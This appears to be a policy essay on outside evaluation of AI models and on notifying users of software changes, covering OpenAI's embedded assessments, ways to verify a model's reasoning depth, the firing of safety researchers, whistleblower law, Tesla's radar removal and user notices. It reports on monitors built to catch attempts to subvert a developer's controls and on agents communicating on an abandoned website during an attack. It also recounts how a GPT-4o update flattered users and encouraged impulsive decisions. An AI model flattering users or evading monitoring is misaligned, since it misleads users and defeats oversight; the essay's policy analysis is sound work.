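A company can also let outsiders study its secrets on its own premises. The simplest version is a reading room, where visitors may examine documents but not take copies away. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a broader arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire working in a secure environment on site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering, depending on the task, some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and technical documentation. Source code can reveal the architecture, so some assessors may be able to learn about a design that OpenAI never publishes.

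Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's controls. That is close to the central claim in a language model's safety case. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Neither assignment is mainly about architecture changes, though Apollo might have to ask about them to judge whether old monitoring results still apply.

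OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if Apollo learned a model's depth only from interviews, it would need OpenAI to attest to the depth before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

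Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a new design is hard to monitor, because the company may have released the model by the time the finding is published.

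Limits on access can also determine what an investigation finds. In a September letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had given METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the operation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from the auditors, and what it had done to find out whether Astra's "recurrent depth" would affect oversight.

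### Checking a claim without seeing the design

Redwood Research thinks evaluators could verify a depth figure without seeing the architecture. They would interview employees, who would also have a way to report a false figure in confidence. A company that lied would therefore have to rely on everyone who knew the true figure to stay silent.

Suppose 30 engineers know the real depth, and each has a 5% chance of speaking up if the developer reports a false figure. The chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If only five engineers know, it drops to 23%. If 30 know but fear cuts each one's chance to 1%, it is 26%. These figures may be too high, because they assume that the engineers decide independently, and one dismissal could discourage all of them.

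Interviews are worse at catching honest mistakes. All 30 engineers might overlook a hidden path from the loops for one word to the loops for the next, which would make the true depth far greater. A well-informed interviewer would ask about this, but one who hasn't seen the design can only ask about possibilities they have thought of.

The company could instead calculate the depth while the evaluator watches. Redwood Research believes that existing consumer AI models can work out a reasonable upper bound from the definition of depth and the details of an architecture. The evaluator could choose the program that does the calculation, watch the company run it on the model's code, and leave with only the result. The evaluator would still have to confirm that this was the code of the model in use, which would probably require some access to the company's servers.

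Another check is to compare the number of operations a model performs with the number of weights it uses. For each word, an ordinary transformer does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight it uses. If it runs all its layers twice, it does about four, and the looped model with 180 layers of computation from 60 layers of weights would do about six. An evaluator who could measure both numbers would notice this much looping without knowing which layers loop. The evaluator would need to use short texts, because long ones require extra computation.

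An evaluator can also test what a model does without written reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra. Such a test requires access to the model but not to its design, and the evaluator learns little from it about how much deeper the next version could be. Redwood Research suggests that companies might also report the greatest depth at which a model would still perform well. An evaluator could partly check that figure by asking the company to raise the number of loops and then repeating the tests. But if the model performed badly, the evaluator wouldn't know whether a little more training would fix it.

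These methods work much better for checking a specific number than a general assurance. No single measurement can confirm a company's claim that it has made no other change that weakens monitoring. The evaluator would have to examine the design and the training records, and doing this in a secure room on the company's premises seems more reliable than conducting interviews.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

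Outside checks often depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 appeal for developers to keep their models monitorable.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two men had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent audit. OpenAI said that all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also denied the dismissals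 were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. In a joint letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

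Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three researchers deny leaking concerns about Astra's monitorability to the news site The Information. Public accounts don't identify the confidential information, which may have had nothing to do with Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished legitimate safety work or enforced reasonable rules.

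Either way, the dispute shows a weakness in informal channels. A company can assign an employee to talk to an evaluator and later decide that he said too much, which may make his colleagues more guarded. A written agreement could reduce this risk by specifying what employees may share and who settles disagreements. The three also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the work has continued, but researchers still object to how limited the access is.

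### What whistleblower protection adds

Legal protection from retaliation could make an engineer more willing to report a false depth figure, but existing law fits Redwood Research's plan poorly. California's SB 53 specifically protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has broken the law.

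A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list. An engineer who designs loops also may not count as someone who manages safety risks, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government. Federal trade-secret law likewise gives employees immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not for disclosing it to an evaluator. For Redwood Research's channel to work, companies would have to waive their confidentiality agreements for such reports, or legislators would have to add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

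Most architecture changes are also legal, so an employee who thinks a regulator should know about one usually has no violation to report. If the law required developers to report depth, leaving out a model or giving a false figure would be a violation, and an employee who reported it would have a much clearer claim to protection. ARI would put whistleblower protection in the same law as the filings it proposes and let a whistleblower's report prompt an examination.

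OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report "severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents, or violations of law". Khan considers these categories too vague for a retaliation case. An employee could most easily rely on "violations of law" if the law specified which changes a developer had to report.

The burden of proof matters too, because employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This gives the employee a real advantage in a dispute over motives, but a court case can take years, and the evaluator will have lost its contact at the company long before it ends.

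Whistleblowers can report only what they recognise as a problem. Some of Boeing's engineers had an honest reason to think MCAS was unremarkable. An outside examiner with access to the design would have been more likely to question that assumption than one who relied on employees to report problems.

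## What users gain from being told

Unlike an outside assessor, who can question engineers and repeat tests, a user usually gets only a few sentences from the developer. The value of a notice therefore depends on what the user can do after reading it.

### Drivers, businesses and bystanders

A driver who is told about a change can watch the system more closely for a while, postpone the update or stop using the feature. In September 2023, a Tesla running a new test version of FSD swerved towards a highway median at high speed, and the driver had to take over. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) recounts that several other drivers reported similar problems and that confusion about what had changed was widespread. If the drivers had known that an update affected highway steering, they might have been readier to intervene. Pilots of the 737 MAX were worse off, since nobody had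 told them that MCAS existed.

A business that builds on a language model can test a new version on its own work. Suppose a hospital has saved 500 old referral letters with summaries that its doctors have checked. If the new model gets 1% of such letters wrong, the hospital has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one error when it reruns them. The hospital could run this test every night without notice of changes, but notice helps it decide when to test and what to add to the test.

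The business can also keep the old version if the supplier allows it. OpenAI gives developers dated versions of some models, which don't change, and other names that always point to the newest version. In a recent developer changelog entry, OpenAI warns that it will regularly update the model behind one product. A business that uses that product accepts future changes without knowing what they will be.

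A bystander benefits from notice of a car's software update only if a driver, regulator, insurer or city acts on it, because a pedestrian can't postpone the update on a passing car or even find out which version it is running. Pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles accounted for about 20% of US road deaths in 2021, according to figures cited in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026). Few of those deaths were related to automation, but they show how many people's safety depends on cars they don't control.

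### Tesla's removal of radar

In spring 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built for North America. Cameras and a neural network took over radar's work. This was an architecture change because it removed a part and changed the information that reached the rest of the system.

Tesla announced on its website that it was dropping radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Says Model 3/Y Deliveries From May 2021 No Longer Include Radar* (2021), the company said it would temporarily limit Autosteer to 75 mph and make the car keep a longer following distance. Two other features, one of which steers the car back if it is about to leave its lane, might not work at delivery. Tesla said it would tell customers who had already ordered a car about the change before delivery.

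Tesla also briefed NHTSA, whose website shows whether a car has four recommended safety technologies: forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two kinds of automatic braking. NHTSA removed the check marks for all four for cars built from 27 April. It explained that it had "no test results for Tesla's recent changes", as quoted in ABC 17 News' *Tesla Model 3 loses key Consumer Reports rankings*. Green Car Reports noted that Tesla's public announcement hadn't mentioned losing these features.

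The magazine Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" label from the Model 3, because a Top Pick must have collision warning and automatic braking as standard. It relied on NHTSA's listing and had not run its own tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, also withdrew its highest safety award.

In June, the IIHS tested a Model 3 without radar. The car earned the top rating for avoiding other vehicles and the second-highest for avoiding pedestrians, the same ratings as the earlier car with radar. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* reports that both organisations restored their endorsements. At the time, NHTSA's website still listed the new cars as lacking collision warning and automatic braking.

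A buyer who knew nothing about radar could understand that a car had lost its safety award. NHTSA, Consumer Reports and the IIHS turned a technical change into information buyers could use by refusing to assume that the old test results still applied. But for about a month, they withheld endorsements from a car that probably deserved them. Tesla could have avoided this by arranging the tests before it sold the cars. Tesla didn't answer when Consumer Reports asked whether it had delivered any cars without working collision warning or automatic braking.

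There is little evidence about how the cars performed later. The IIHS tests measured whether the car braked for an obstacle, not how often it braked for no reason. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, after 354 complaints in nine months. Many of those cars had no radar, but some did, and complaints can't establish the cause. Crash rates for otherwise similar Teslas with and without radar would be better evidence, but Tesla hasn't published them.

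Ratings based on when a car was built also don't reflect later updates. In July 2021, version 9 of FSD stopped using radar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. A car could therefore have radar, and a rating earned with it, even though its FSD software no longer used the sensor.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" to how the model responded, "making it more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Over the weekend, users posted many examples on social media of ChatGPT flattering them, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025). The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.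 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause of the model's flattery in unusual detail. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

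The new version did well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

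A duty to report architecture changes would not have covered this update, because OpenAI had changed only the training. OpenAI did tell users about the update, but later admitted that its notes contained too little information. Although it could not have warned them about a fault it hadn't found, it could have disclosed the new reward, the lack of a test for flattery and the testers' unease. An outside researcher might then have looked for flattery on the first day. Most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would not have looked, and restoring the old version helped them far more than a better notice could have.

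OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. In June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice feature could reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts or music. But its notes on three updates to its faster "Instant" models in February and March 2026 list only improvements.

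On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at two settings, and by mistake also reduced it at the "Extended" setting. Its release notes explain this in an entry dated 4 February, when it corrected the mistake. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended for hard problems got less thinking than they had asked for. A developer could similarly change the number of loops in a looped model without telling users at the time.

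### Whether people read and understand notices

*Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) finds that almost 60% of the users surveyed barely read the information that comes with ordinary software updates.

Users can also know about a warning without acting on it. In a November survey, puls Marktforschung (2016) asked 675 German Tesla owners whether they were familiar with the warnings about using Autopilot properly, and 98% said yes. Tesla published the results. However, a later IIHS survey of Autopilot users found that 42% were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, according to Futurism. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but the second makes the high awareness figure much less reassuring.

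A product's name can also influence users more than its manual does. In late 2018, the IIHS surveyed 2,005 drivers about several assistance systems, identified by name (Sumagaysay, *Study*, 2019). Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019) reports that almost half thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", although Tesla's manual said otherwise.

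Users who aren't told about a change may not notice it. Mohanty and colleagues asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using facial recognition. Each person did eight searches, each with one of two models, and after every search but the first, judged whether the model had changed since the last one. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when there was one and 62% of the time when there wasn't.

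In a second study, 10 experienced users could switch between the models for two weeks, knowing only that one was "new". They preferred the new model for 54 of 100 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination of the two for 19. They invented conflicting explanations of how the models differed. One thought the new model read writing on the photographs, and others found the old one slower, though both took the same time. A notice that only announces a new version can leave users with false beliefs about it.

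Such beliefs matter because a more accurate system can make its users' decisions less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's advice about elderly patients. Suppose half her patients are elderly, and she follows the AI for them and her own judgement, which is right 90% of the time, for the rest.

| | AI's accuracy, elderly patients | AI's accuracy, other patients | Doctor's overall accuracy with her old habits |
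|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 98% | 70% | 94% |
| After the update | 92% | 99% | 91% |

The AI's average accuracy rises from 84% to 95.5%, but the doctor's falls because she still ignores the AI where it has improved most. If a notice included the new figures, she could follow the AI for every patient and be right 95.5% of the time. A notice with only the words "improved accuracy" would not help her decide when to trust the AI.

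### How drivers adapt after an update

Drivers face a similar problem when an update changes how a car brakes or steers. In the dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) found that people who had tried a new collision-warning system felt more confident that they understood it but did not understand it any better. Experience did improve understanding of a system that helped control the car. Drivers found a new system easier to understand where it worked like the old one and harder where it was inconsistent with it.

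Practice doesn't reliably correct these mistakes. The American drivers' association AAA followed 39 people for six months as they learned to use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. According to AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn’t Equal Perfect*, people who learned only through experience still had misconceptions about what the system could do.

Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, soon after version 12 reached customers. One said he had to "restart" his trust after each update, relearning what the car could and couldn't do. Another complained that FSD came without an instruction booklet. Many learned from YouTube or other owners, and several wanted Tesla to explain the system's limits more clearly. One driver said the car behaved the same way at a familiar junction 98 times out of 100 and then did something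 different. Such inconsistency may make it hard for drivers to tell whether an update has changed the car's behavior. The sample was small, and most participants were enthusiasts who used FSD for at least 90% of their driving.

More detail isn't always better. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which very specific explanations of a car's actions made people more anxious without making them feel safer. None of these studies measured whether better notices prevented crashes.

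### What a useful notice would contain

UN Regulation 156 already requires carmakers to tell users about changes to a car's functions. A more useful notice would also cover known weaknesses, earlier test results that no longer apply, and how to keep the old version. Here is an invented example:

The developer of a hypothetical driver-assistance system, Lane Helper 9, could tell drivers that the car now changes lanes without asking them first and brakes later when traffic ahead slows down. The developer could also warn them to be ready to brake, because the car reacts more slowly to cyclists at dusk and braked late in 9 of 300 tests, compared with 2 of 300 for version 8. Drivers would learn that one neural network has replaced the separate detection and planning software, so the published results for braking at night, which came from version 8, do not apply to version 9. Lane Helper would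 not switch on after dark until the developer had repeated those tests. Drivers could keep version 8 by choosing "Keep current version" in Settings before 1 March, and the developer would provide security fixes for it until 1 September.

Most drivers need only the first two items. The third, the only one about architecture, would mainly help a reviewer decide whether to suspend a rating, as the IIHS did with Tesla. A business that builds on a language model would need a longer version that includes the tests the developer repeated and the dated name of the old model. The change log for Astra's system card is a partial precedent, since OpenAI used it to record when it clarified which alignment tests it built after training.

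The option to keep the old version would have protected ChatGPT users in April 2025, even though OpenAI didn't know about the fault in the new one. But developers can't offer this option forever, because running old models takes computing power. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring its o3 model, and about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement date. The option also shouldn't apply when an update repairs a dangerous fault. A driver who refused such a repair, for example, would put other people at risk.

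A company might also use a notice to shift blame. If the car in the example hit a cyclist at dusk, the manufacturer could point out that it had told the driver to be ready to brake. The cyclist, who never saw the notice, would have been better protected by a regulator that asked whether 9 late reactions in 300 tests were acceptable.
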